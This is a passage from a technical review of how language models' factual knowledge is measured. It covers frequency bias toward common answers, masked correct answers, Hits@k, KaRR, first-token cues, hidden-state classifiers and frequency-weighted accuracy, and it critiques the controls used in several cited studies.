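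The large difference between the first and last rows is weaker evidence than it appears, however, because setting the correct answer's support requires knowing the answer and pushes the state directly towards that token. The same push might make a wrong answer win almost as often. Repeating the test with one of the decoys would show how much of the 83–92% is specific to correct answers. Ruscio and Thompson present the result as showing what is sufficient for the correct token to win, not what originally caused the error.

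The push sometimes fails because token vectors overlap, so moving the state towards the correct token can also raise its rival's score. Ruscio and Thompson calculated in advance which cases would leave the rival ahead. These cases made up 7.3–16.4% of failures in the first eight models, and none of them recovered. In Qwen3, the share was 50.7% for the smallest model and 14.3% for the largest.

These results replace some from an earlier version of the paper, in which the code normalised the final state twice. Normalising rescales the state before the model scores the tokens, so doing it twice distorted every measurement at the last layer. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn the earlier version's conclusion that some models fail because the correct answer has too little support and others because the rival has too much. Under the revised procedure, setting the correct answer's support corrects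 90.7% of failures in Qwen2.5 3B, where it had seemed to have almost no effect.

Liu and colleagues also weakened a frequency direction, but tested the effect on school-level maths problems. With the direction at 65% of its normal strength, Llama 3.2 3B made 14.3% fewer errors, raising its accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. In one problem, the original model left the host of a party out of its count. The word "invited", which would have led it to include him, had a probability of 16% but ranked below a comma and "and". Weakening the direction put "invited" first. The best strength improved accuracy in all nine models tested, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two. Choosing the best of several strengths also makes some improvement likely by chance.

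### Common answers that are not common words

Removing the frequency direction, like comparing word frequencies, can miss a preference for answers that are common only within one relation. For example, if a model gives "Antarctica" as the continent of every island, removing the direction would, if anything, reinforce that answer, because "Antarctica" is a fairly rare word.

The baseline doesn't isolate these preferences either, because it averages over questions about different relations. If a model tends to answer "politician" for anyone's occupation, most of that tendency would appear in the item-specific part of the margin, although it has nothing to do with the person. Averaging each relation separately would move that tendency into the baseline. Subtracting a prompt-only vector makes a similar correction, which raised scores on WIKI-UNI. The 1.7–5.4% may therefore underestimate the errors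 caused by frequency bias in the wider sense.

Weak support also doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. Ruscio and Thompson tried up to four prompt formats for each question and, in each of the first eight models, found 18 to 45 cases where one format produced the correct answer and another did not. They took the state from the successful prompt about three-quarters of the way through the network, copied it into the failed run, and let the remaining layers finish. The correct token then came first in 55.6–88.9% of cases, compared with 0–12.0% when the state came from a different question. The answer is equally common whichever format the prompt uses, so its frequency alone can't explain why one format fails.

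In some failures, the correct answer was readable with the logit lens. Ruscio and Thompson matched each of these with an unreadable failure that had a similar margin, then set the correct answer's support in both. In the first eight models, the readable failures recovered 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points less often. An answer's being readable in the middle layers therefore doesn't mean it almost won.

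### The first token is not the whole answer

Ruscio and Thompson set the answer's support and let the first eight models finish their answers. In the cases the models had previously failed, the first token was now correct 82.7–92.5% of the time, but the full answer was correct only 30.5–38.0% of the time. For Qwen3, the full answer was correct 20.7–37.1% of the time. Many names begin with the same token, so a model can start correctly and then name someone else.

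Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found the same problem without changing the model's state. For each question, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the correct answer. In nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, this total was at least 20% for 16–47% of the wrong answers. But in about four-fifths of those cases, the model began with a correct token and went wrong later. For example, it might write "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", so a high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was representing the economist.

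In the remaining cases, which make up 2.9–10.2% of all errors, a different first token won. Sometimes the correct answer lost because its probability was split among several first tokens. For Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model gave "Saint" 24%, "C" 13% and "St" 12%, together about half of the total probability, but a wrong answer beginning with "Mos" came first with 31%. This can happen whether or not the wrong answer is common. The split was most noticeable in small models and models without instruction tuning.

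### When the model can work out the answer

It is hard to be sure that a model ever learned the answer to a factual question. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* by using tasks whose answers follow from the prompt. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to count repeated letters, decode words in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet, and form acronyms from the first letters of words. In one example, the model correctly decoded the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l one by one, then gave the word as "infield" instead of "infidel".

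The model counted letters accurately when the correct count was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, but almost never otherwise. Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies.

| | Counting | Shifted letters | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| One layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
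| Frequency direction removed | 19.8% | – | 6.7% |

The added instruction contains no information about the answers, so the gains in counting and acronyms suggest that the model could already solve many of these problems. Testing a different instruction of similar length, such as "check your answer carefully", would show whether mentioning prior knowledge matters.

Fine-tuning gave larger gains but is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability, because it can teach the task. Zhang and colleagues kept every test answer out of the training examples, which prevents the model from memorising those answers but not from learning how to form an acronym. They also fine-tuned the model on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where no answer is especially common. The gains there were smaller, which supports their view that fine-tuning works partly by reducing the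 preference for common answers. After fine-tuning, accuracy in the counting task fell as the sequences got longer, without the earlier peaks at multiples of ten.

To locate the preference, Zhang and colleagues asked the model to guess an answer before it had seen the input, and compared the ranking of its guesses with the logit lens ranking at each layer. In most layers, the two rankings were significantly correlated for either nearly all questions or nearly none. They conclude that only some layers encode the preference. But their test for the shifted letters used 10,000 words, and with that many, even a correlation below 0.05 can be statistically significant. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the preference is strong in the layers where it appears.

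*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports a related pattern in character counting. The models contained information about the correct count, but their later layers increasingly favoured wrong answers. A component of the final layer alone suppressed about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability.

Zhang and colleagues agree with Ruscio and Thompson that a model can hold evidence for an answer it doesn't give, and that removing a frequency direction is not a reliable remedy. Removing it raised counting accuracy by about eight points but roughly halved accuracy on acronyms. The two studies differ in how much evidence they find for a hidden correct answer. An instruction alone made Llama 3 about four times as accurate at counting and acronyms, while no single reader could recover the correct answer in most of the PopQA failures. The tasks probably explain much of this difference.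 A prompt with 23 letters contains everything needed to count them, whereas a model can know an obscure author's birthplace only if it learned it in training.

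## Does a correct answer below first place count as knowledge?

A model gets no credit under P@1 for ranking the correct answer second, so P@1 can't reveal masking. One remedy is to count a fact as known if the correct answer is among the model's k highest-ranked candidates. The share of facts that pass this test is called Hits@k, and Hits@1 is the same as P@1.

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Hits@k to argue that models hold many more facts than they state. In their opening example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. They tested nine open models on facts from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, and from two databases about films and books. They report that Llama 3 8B scores 17.2% at Hits@1 and 57.9% at Hits@5 on DBpedia.

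Their detailed results don't support the 57.9%. They divided the DBpedia facts into three groups by popularity, and at k = 5 the model scores 48.3%, 42.4% and 36.9% on them, so its overall score can't be above 48.3%. But even the lowest score is more than double the 17.2%, so the rise still needs an explanation.

### What counts as a hit

Tao and colleagues look only at the model's first token, which may be part of a word. They count a hit if any of the top k candidates for that token shares at least three consecutive characters with the correct answer. By that rule, "and" is a hit for "Finland" and "the" is a hit for "Netherlands". Wrong answers can also be hits, since "Austria" begins with the same five letters as "Australia".

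A longer list will contain more such accidental matches. Qwen2 1.5B answered only 1.2% of the questions about popular DBpedia facts correctly, yet it scored 75.3% at Hits@100. On popular books, Llama 3 8B scored 67.8% at Hits@100, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored only 44.2%. Tao and colleagues conclude that larger models don't necessarily have richer memories. But accidental matches could produce the same result if the smaller model's lists are more varied.

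In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) avoid partial matches by comparing whole answers. They give the model 100 possible objects for each fact and multiply each object's token probabilities. The fact counts as known if the correct object has the highest product. A tester could use the same products to calculate Hits@k without counting "and" as a match for "Finland".

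### What a fixed list scores

Even with exact matching, a guesser can score well on Hits@k without knowing anything about the subjects. In the relation with 70 jazz musicians and ten other genres with 3 musicians each, a guesser could list jazz and the same four other genres for every musician. That list contains the correct genre for 70 + 4 × 3 = 82 of the 100 musicians, so it scores 82% at Hits@5. On LAMA, a fixed list of each relation's five most common answers would score 48.0%.

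The usual correction for chance doesn't solve this problem. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) calculates that a random ranking of N candidates puts the correct one in the top k with probability k/N. It rescales the score so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1:

adjusted Hits@k = (Hits@k − k/N) / (1 − k/N).

With 11 genres, the chance level at k = 5 is 45%, and the fixed list still gets an adjusted score of 0.67. The formula assumes that a guesser picks every candidate equally often, but a sensible guesser picks the common ones. The assumption is even less realistic for Llama 3, which chooses from about 128,000 tokens. Random guessing there would score less than 0.01% at Hits@5, so almost any result would look like knowledge.

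A better baseline uses the model's own lists with the subjects shuffled. To check a musician's genre, the tester uses the list the model gave for another musician, chosen at random from those with a different correct genre. If the first musician's genre is in that list, it must be there for some reason other than evidence about the first musician. The tester can then replace k/N in the formula with the score from these shuffled lists.

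The table compares the fixed list with a model whose evidence always points to the correct genre but which always ranks jazz first. If the correct genre isn't jazz, this model ranks it second. It ranks the other genres in random order.

| | Hits@5 | Adjusted for random guessing | Hits@5, subjects shuffled | Adjusted for shuffled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 82% | 0.67 | 82% | 0 |
| Model with evidence | 100% | 1 | 81% | 1 |

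The two musicians need different genres because the control would otherwise penalise a model for having learned common facts. Most randomly chosen musicians in this relation play jazz, so "jazz" would appear on most lists even if the model had learned each musician's genre.

Tao and colleagues did not shuffle the subjects. They defend Hits@k as a measure of knowledge by noting that the gap between scores at k = 1 and at higher k appears in every domain, and that Hits@k ranks models differently from accuracy. Both patterns could also appear if common answers and partial matches inflated the scores.

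### When the top answer is "unsure"

Part of the gap comes from the prompt, which told models to answer "unsure" if they didn't know. More than half of Llama 3 8B's responses on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. In those cases the correct answer may have ranked below a refusal rather than a common wrong answer. The prompt probably makes "unsure" more likely even before it names a subject, so this can also be a form of prompt bias.

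Tao and colleagues removed "unsure" from the candidates to see which answers ranked below it. They also removed blanks, very short tokens and words such as "the". They then added the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model finish its answer. On popular DBpedia facts, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B. For Mistral 7B it hardly changed, from 16.5% to 16.7%.

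This test is stricter than Hits@k because the model has to produce the whole answer. Llama 3 8B gains 3.8 points, far less than it does at Hits@5, although the test tries only one token and would miss an answer in fourth place. Some of the recovered answers may also be lucky guesses, since a model that can't answer "unsure" has to give some other answer. Repeating the test with invented subjects would show which answers the model gives by default.

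### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.) defines a model's knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher, so the result depends on the scoring method. An *external* scorer may use only the probabilities that the model gives to its output, while an *internal* scorer may also use the model's hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal scorer ranks the answers clearly better than every external one.

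The three external scorers are the probability that the model produces the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). P(True) is the probability that the model responds "True" when shown the question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The internal scorer is a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden state to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

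"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It left out music genres, among other relations, because the answers are too easy to guess. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing, as it was for 64% of the questions.

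The classifier ranked answers better than every external scorer for all three models and all four relations. Its score was on average 40% higher than the best external scorer's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In one example, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Classifier |
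|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The classifier ranks the answers perfectly, but so does a much simpler rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contain the full correct answer, but this leaves in a question that contains only one word of "Volvo Buses". The classifier learned from 500 questions per relation, which may be enough to pick up such a rule. Even a network with no earlier training learned to name the manufacturers of most products when Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned it.

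For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1% and never produced it in other words. This limits the classifier's practical use, because it can only select answers that the model produces. Using it to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

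The missing answers come from a database, whereas the model wrote the others, and this difference has nothing to do with knowledge. In the classifier's training data, the correct answers matched the database's wording exactly, and the model generated the wrong ones using a setting that makes its output more random. The classifier may therefore have learned to prefer answers that look like database entries. One could test this by taking the correct answer to a different question about the same relation, adding it to the list of candidates, and counting how often the classifier ranks it first.

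### Hidden or only masked?

None of the three external scorers removes the prompt's preference for common answers. A tester could remove it by dividing each answer's probability by its prompt-only probability. This score would also be external, because it needs only the model's output. If it ranked the answers as well as the classifier does, the knowledge would be masked by common answers but not hidden in the sense of *Inside-Out*.

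*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a case where most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output. Qwen3 models received the premises of a logical argument and had to answer yes or no to whether a conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The smallest model answered "yes" every time.

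They measured how well different scores separate valid conclusions from invalid ones, using AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing "yes" or "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC, score of "yes" minus score of "no" | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
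| AUC, classifier reading hidden states | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the smallest model Villuri and colleagues tested, "yes" always scored higher than "no", but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Subtracting a fixed number from that margin raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%, even though they chose the number using other kinds of argument. The bias toward "yes" was like the bias toward common answers in a knowledge probe. Estimating the correction from meaningless placeholder input, as contextual calibration does, raised accuracy to only 55.9%, and the estimate varied widely with the placeholder.

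Adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so that can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. Frequency bias can change the ranking because it adds a different amount to each answer's score. Villuri and colleagues recommend that claims based on hidden states include a comparison with output scores corrected for this kind of bias.

They also ran a version of the shuffling control. The classifier's AUC was 0.962 with the right premises, 0.828 with premises from another problem and 0.817 with none. Most of its success therefore came from the conclusion alone, perhaps because an altered sentence often sounds less plausible. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion kept the same words but swapped two roles. The AUC was then 0.915 with the right premises and 0.592 with none.

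In a separate test where the models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as the hidden states did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which is less likely when the answer is a single name, so the result doesn't carry over directly to factual questions.

### Giving the model the first token

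In first-token cueing, Sok and colleagues start the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and test whether the model can finish the answer. Their main results exclude single-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

They also checked whether a correct beginning was among the model's candidates, meaning the most probable first tokens that together have 95% of the probability. The table divides the errors of Llama 3.1 8B by whether any candidate could begin the correct answer. The last column shows how often at least one candidate led to a correct answer when they tried them all.

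| | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue | Corrected by at least one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct start among the candidates | 43% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Correct start not among them | 57% | 40.4% | 24.8% |

The last column, like the best-prompt oracle, gives the model several chances to be right. The cue gives the model only one chance but reveals part of the answer. For example, "Paris" is an easy guess if you are asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and told that its name starts with "P".

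Several controls address this problem. Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy by an average of 22.7 points across 16 models. In the two Llama 3.1 models tested, a plausible but wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. These results show that a cue has to be correct to help, but they don't show that the model knew the answer, because a wrong beginning doesn't reveal part of the answer the way a correct one can.

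Sok and colleagues also tested whether the cue works by giving the answer away, in which case it should help most when only one answer in the dataset begins with its token. On questions where the correct first token was not among the candidates, the cue beat trying all the candidates by about 8 points when its token was unique to one answer, and by 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers shared it. The advantage almost disappeared when more than 20 answers shared the token. This is some evidence against the simple guessing explanation, although answers with unusual beginnings may also be less familiar to the model.

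The strongest control swaps cues between questions. Sok and colleagues paired questions that ask for the same type of answer, such as a city, but whose correct answers begin differently. They gave the model each question once with its own cue and once with its partner's. Each token was therefore the right cue once and the wrong cue once, which cancels any general preference for common tokens. They also compared only cases in which the model had given the two cues similar probabilities.

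Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer about as often with the wrong cue (78%) as with the right one (74%). But it continued more confidently after the right cue in 66.7% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The other three models tested did so in 60.0% to 65.0% of cases. If Llama always favoured the right cue when it had evidence and otherwise chose at random, 66.7% would mean it had evidence for about a third of the questions. That evidence could be a remembered fact or a clue in the question, such as an Italian-sounding name.

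Recognising the right beginning is still easier than finding it. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B complete 36 answers to each question, one starting with each letter and digit. At least one answer was correct for 64.2% of the questions, but choosing among them by the model's own probabilities raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model's usual answer began with the wrong character, the model was more confident after the correct character than after most others, but it was more confident than after the usual wrong character only 39.9% of the time. This fits masking, although the study did not check whether the answers given higher confidence were common ones.

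The two studies of first tokens seem to differ on how model size matters. Yeom and colleagues counted the wrong answers where the model had given a correct first token at least 20% probability. Their share of all wrong answers rose from 16% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 47% in one with 70 billion, while the total number of wrong answers fell from 2,559 to 1,659 out of 3,000. In the study by Sok and colleagues, however, the cue corrected 40% to 50% of errors in all but the three weakest models, whatever their size.

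### Stored but not recalled in frontier models

Most of these methods need output probabilities or hidden states, which developers of the strongest models seldom provide in full. Calderon and colleagues instead compare a model's answers to different kinds of questions. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, usually about 100 words. Their test covers 2,150 facts. The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right, so a correct answer that appears only occasionally doesn't count.

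GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored nearly all the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when answering directly. When they could reason first, they still failed to recall 11–12%. In GPT-5.2, failures to recall stored facts made up more than 70% of all failures. Small models lacked far more of the facts. Gemma 3 1B lacked 85% of them, compared with 23% for Gemma 3 27B.

The size of the recall gap depends partly on how "stored" and "known" are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model passes just one test, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Two of those questions ask for the subject, which knowledge probes rarely do. When the questions asked only for the object, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored.

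The passage could also help a model infer a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess from the text. A further check would be to replace the subject's name throughout the passage with an invented one. If the model still gave the same answer, it would be getting that answer from the rest of the passage.

Reasoning provides some separate evidence that facts a model has stored but does not directly recall differ from facts it has not stored. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the first group but only 5–20% of the second. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning can bring out answers to simple factual questions that a model would otherwise almost never reach. But when a model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

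### One masked fact under each test

The earlier example, with a common wrong answer A and a rarer correct answer B, shows how these methods differ. One model has evidence that favours B tenfold. Another has learned nothing about the subject, so naming the subject doesn't change its probabilities. The prompt makes A so likely that both models rank A first and B second, ahead of fifteen other answers. B is several tokens long, and no other answer begins the same way.

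| Test | Model with evidence for B | Model with no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| P@1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hits@5 | Hit | Hit |
| Share of wrong answers that B beats, by output probability | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Same, by a classifier reading hidden states | Up to 16 of 16 | About half, unless it has learned which answers are usual |
| First-token cue | Produces B | Probably produces B |
| Cues swapped between questions | More confident after B's first token | No consistent preference |
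| Stored and recalled, by repeated answers | Not recalled, but stored if the passage brings out B | Not stored, unless the passage gives B away |
| Probability divided by prompt-only probability | B first | All answers tied |

P@1 does not capture the evidence for B. Hits@5 and the ranking by output probability credit B, but they give the same credit to the model that knows nothing. A plain cue has the same weakness. Swapping the cues or dividing by the prompt-only probabilities distinguishes the two models, because both methods measure what changes with the question. Only the division shows why B ranked below A, since it compares A's advantage before and after the prompt names the subject.

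## How do conclusions change when scoring takes frequency into account?

A tester can take frequency into account in two ways that are easy to confuse. Balancing by answer frequency gives every possible answer equal weight, so a model can no longer score well by always giving the common answer. Grouping by fact frequency sorts facts by how often the training text mentions them, which shows how much exposure a model needs to learn a fact.

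### Giving every answer equal weight

Suppose two models are tested on the relation with 70 jazz musicians and 3 musicians in each of ten other genres. One model always answers "jazz". The other is right about half of the jazz musicians and 80% of the rest.

| | Always "jazz" | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz musicians, correct | 70 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Other musicians, correct | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
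| P@1 | 70% | 59% |
| Average over the eleven answers | 9% | 77% |

For the last row, the tester calculates the accuracy for each genre separately and then averages the eleven results. With K possible answers, and a(o) as the accuracy on facts whose correct answer is o, the score is

average by answer = (1/K) Σ a(o).

For the second model, that is (50% + 10 × 80%) / 11 = 77%. The ranking of the two models reverses.

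Under this score, a guesser that ignores the subject always gets 1/K, which is 9% for the eleven genres here. If it names genre o with probability q(o) whoever the musician is, its accuracy on musicians of that genre is also q(o). These probabilities add up to 1, so their average over the K genres is 1/K.

Balancing the dataset itself, as WIKI-UNI does, has a similar effect but discards facts. Averaging keeps them all but makes the score noisier. One more correct answer about a jazz musician adds 0.13 points to the average, while one about a blues musician adds 3. If we treat the facts as independent, the second model's standard error rises from 4.7 points under P@1 to 6.7 with averaging.

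Averaging removes the reward for guessing, but it doesn't recover masked facts. Both of the earlier models that always answered A score 50%, even though one had no evidence for the right answer and the other had tenfold evidence for it. To tell them apart, we need their probabilities.

### Scoring by probability ratios

Dong, Xu and colleagues, in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, proposed a score of this kind in 2023. Their knowledge assessment risk ratio, or KaRR, compares the probability of the correct object o with two baselines:

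KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) ].

P(o | s, r) is the object's probability when the prompt contains both the subject s and the relation r. P(o | r) is its average probability when the prompt keeps the relation but names other subjects, and P(o | s) is its average probability when the prompt keeps the subject but expresses other relations. For example, the method compares the probability of "playwright" after "Shakespeare worked as a" with its probability after "Thomas Edison worked as a" and after "Shakespeare married a". Dividing by P(o | r) corrects for answers that are likely after the prompt whatever the subject. Dividing by P(o | s) corrects for words that often appear with the subject, as Toronto does with Canada. The method also adds up the probabilities of alternative names, such as "dramatist" for "playwright".

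A fact counts as known if its KaRR is above 22. Dong and colleagues chose this threshold so that the share of 200 sampled facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, counts as knowing would match the share that human raters judged it to know. A model's overall score is the share of 10,691 facts whose KaRR is above the threshold.

With a fixed threshold, a common answer can fail even when the model knows it just as well as a rare answer that passes. Suppose a model is certain that a musician plays jazz but gives "jazz" an average probability of 0.70 for other musicians. The first ratio is then at most 1.43. To reach the threshold of 22, the model would have to give "jazz" a probability below 0.3% when the prompt names the musician without asking about genre. For a genre with an average probability of 0.03, a probability below 7% is enough.

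Dong and colleagues also tested whether the method accepts false facts. In 14 LAMA relations, they replaced correct objects with wrong ones that the templates made likely even without a subject. The table shows how many facts each method accepted as known by GPT-2 XL. The figures for true facts are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| A fact counts as known if | True facts accepted | False facts accepted |
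|---|---|---|
| The object ranks first | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| The object is in the top ten | 17.0% | 64.3% |
| KaRR is above 22 | 16.9% | 1.9% |

Counting the top ten answers accepted false facts almost four times as often as true ones, which shows how easily common answers inflate Hits@k. KaRR did far better, but the test's design explains part of its success. The template favours every false object, so P(o | r) was high and KaRR's ratio was low. True facts with the same common objects would make a harder test, and the jazz calculation suggests that KaRR would reject many of them.

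The study scores 20 models but doesn't report their ordinary accuracy, so it can't show how ranking them by KaRR differs from ranking them by accuracy. The choice of baseline does matter a great deal, though. The table gives each model's score and rank.

| Model | Compared with other subjects | Compared with other relations | Both (KaRR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 19.9 (1st) | 42.3 (7th) | 23.1 (1st) |
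| GPT-Neo 2.65B | 13.0 (2nd) | 29.2 (15th) | 13.4 (8th) |
| WizardLM 13B | 1.1 (19th) | 50.2 (1st) | 16.9 (4th) |

For about half of the facts, stating the relation made WizardLM much more likely to give the correct object, but naming the particular subject rarely did. Only the comparison with other subjects removes the prompt's bias toward certain objects, so WizardLM's fourth place is weak evidence of its knowledge of individual subjects. All 20 models are also scored with the same threshold, which fits GPT-2 XL, and a model with more extreme probabilities could pass it more often without having more knowledge.

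### How often did the model read the fact?

These scores don't show whether a model got a fact wrong because the fact rarely appeared in its training text. Grouping facts by how often they appear there can show this, but used alone, it can make guessing look like learning.

Suppose 70 of the 100 musicians are well documented, and 60 of those play jazz. Of the 30 obscure musicians, only 10 play jazz. The rest of each group is spread evenly over the ten other genres. The model that always answers "jazz" scores 86% on the well-documented musicians and 33% on the obscure ones, so it looks as if it learned more about the musicians it saw more often in training. Computing accuracy separately for each genre and then averaging over the 11 genres gives 9% for both groups.

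*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem by using BEAR, the probe in which all answers for a relation are correct equally often. The researchers trained eight models on the same five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Each of the four model designs has a small version with about 200 million parameters and a medium one with about 400 million. GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, the design behind most current language models. xLSTM and Mamba2 instead update a running summary of the text as they process it.

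A fact's estimated frequency is the number of sentences that contain both its subject and its object, under any of their listed names. A sentence with "Boeing 747" and "Boeing" counts towards the fact that Boeing makes the aircraft, even if the sentence is about something else.

They then sorted the facts into groups by frequency and combined the groups' accuracies into one score:

weighted accuracy = Σ wᵢ × accᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−0.05 × lᵢ).

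Here accᵢ is the accuracy in group i and lᵢ is the lowest count that belongs to the group. Facts that never appear in a sentence get no weight. The table shows an invented example with three groups of equal size.

| Sentences with the fact | Weight | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0.951 | 20% | 30% |
| 16–127 | 0.449 | 40% | 45% |
| 128 or more | 0.002 | 90% | 60% |
| Plain average | | 50% | 45% |
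| Weighted accuracy | | 26% | 35% |

Model Y overtakes Model X because the formula gives the most frequent facts about 570 times less weight than the rarest ones. The score therefore depends almost entirely on rare facts, and reporting it alone would hide that Model Y misses 40% of the most frequent facts.

### Which designs differ on rare facts?

Among the real models, the medium Llama had the highest weighted accuracy (27.9%) and the small xLSTM had the lowest (21.7%).

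| Design | Under 1,024 sentences, small | Under 1,024, medium | 1,024 or more, small | 1,024 or more, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

The medium version of every design beats the small one on the rarer facts, but on the frequent facts this holds only for GPT-2 and xLSTM. The medium Mamba2 leads the medium GPT-2 by 1.9 points on the rarer facts but trails it by 6.1 on the frequent ones.

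The best and worst models are 9.3 percentage points apart on frequent facts and 6.5 apart on rarer ones, although Christoph and colleagues conclude that the models perform similarly on frequent facts and differ on rare ones. Larger models have a consistent advantage only on the rarer facts. Judging by the overall scores, only about 3% of BEAR's facts are in the frequent group, so chance may explain some of the differences there. But the small Llama also leads on frequent facts in BEAR-big, a larger version of the probe.

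The study also fits a curve for the probability of answering correctly after x sentences:

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α.

A model with a higher α learns more from each sentence. The small GPT-2 has an α of 0.084 and the medium Llama has 0.120. By this formula, the small GPT-2 needs about 840 sentences to have a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the medium Llama needs about 110. These numbers are rough because the curve rises too slowly. It predicts 62% accuracy for the medium Llama at 1,024 sentences, but the model's measured accuracy on facts with at least that many sentences was 85.4%.

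An advantage of α is that it depends less on which facts the tester chooses. Christoph and colleagues drew one set of 1,000 mostly rare facts and another of mostly frequent ones. Plain accuracy differed substantially between the sets, weighted accuracy differed less, and α differed least.

### Counting entities instead of strings

Matching names is an unreliable way to count mentions. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team, and a text about the team may call it "the Bills" or "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels each mention in English Wikipedia with the Wikidata identifier of the person, place or thing it refers to. It combines Wikipedia's own links with one program that identifies names and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to.

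They compared this index with string searches for 1,000 entities, using an AI model to judge whether each passage really mentioned the entity. When they retrieved many passages per entity, over 97% of those from the index were correct. Accuracy fell to 84% for a search for the exact name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included alternative names.

Christoph and colleagues used the last kind of search. Their counts are probably more accurate than the 27% figure suggests, because a sentence counted only if it contained both the subject and the object, and two mistaken matches rarely occur together. But errors are still likely for short or ambiguous names.

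With the better counts, Gottesman and colleagues compared several predictors of whether a model answers correctly. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer was the best predictor, ahead of the number that mention only one of them and Wikipedia page views. Their own one-billion-parameter model correctly answered 7.4% of all PopQA questions, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together.

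Among the LMEnt models, larger ones did better on facts found in at least 100 passages but hardly better on rarer ones. This seems to contradict the results of Christoph and colleagues on model size. The type of test may explain part of the disagreement. BEAR gives a model a list of candidate answers, so a model that has only weakly learned a fact can still pick the right one. The LMEnt models had to produce the answer themselves, and all of them may have failed on the rarest facts. If so, extra size helps most with facts of medium difficulty, and which facts those are depends on the test.

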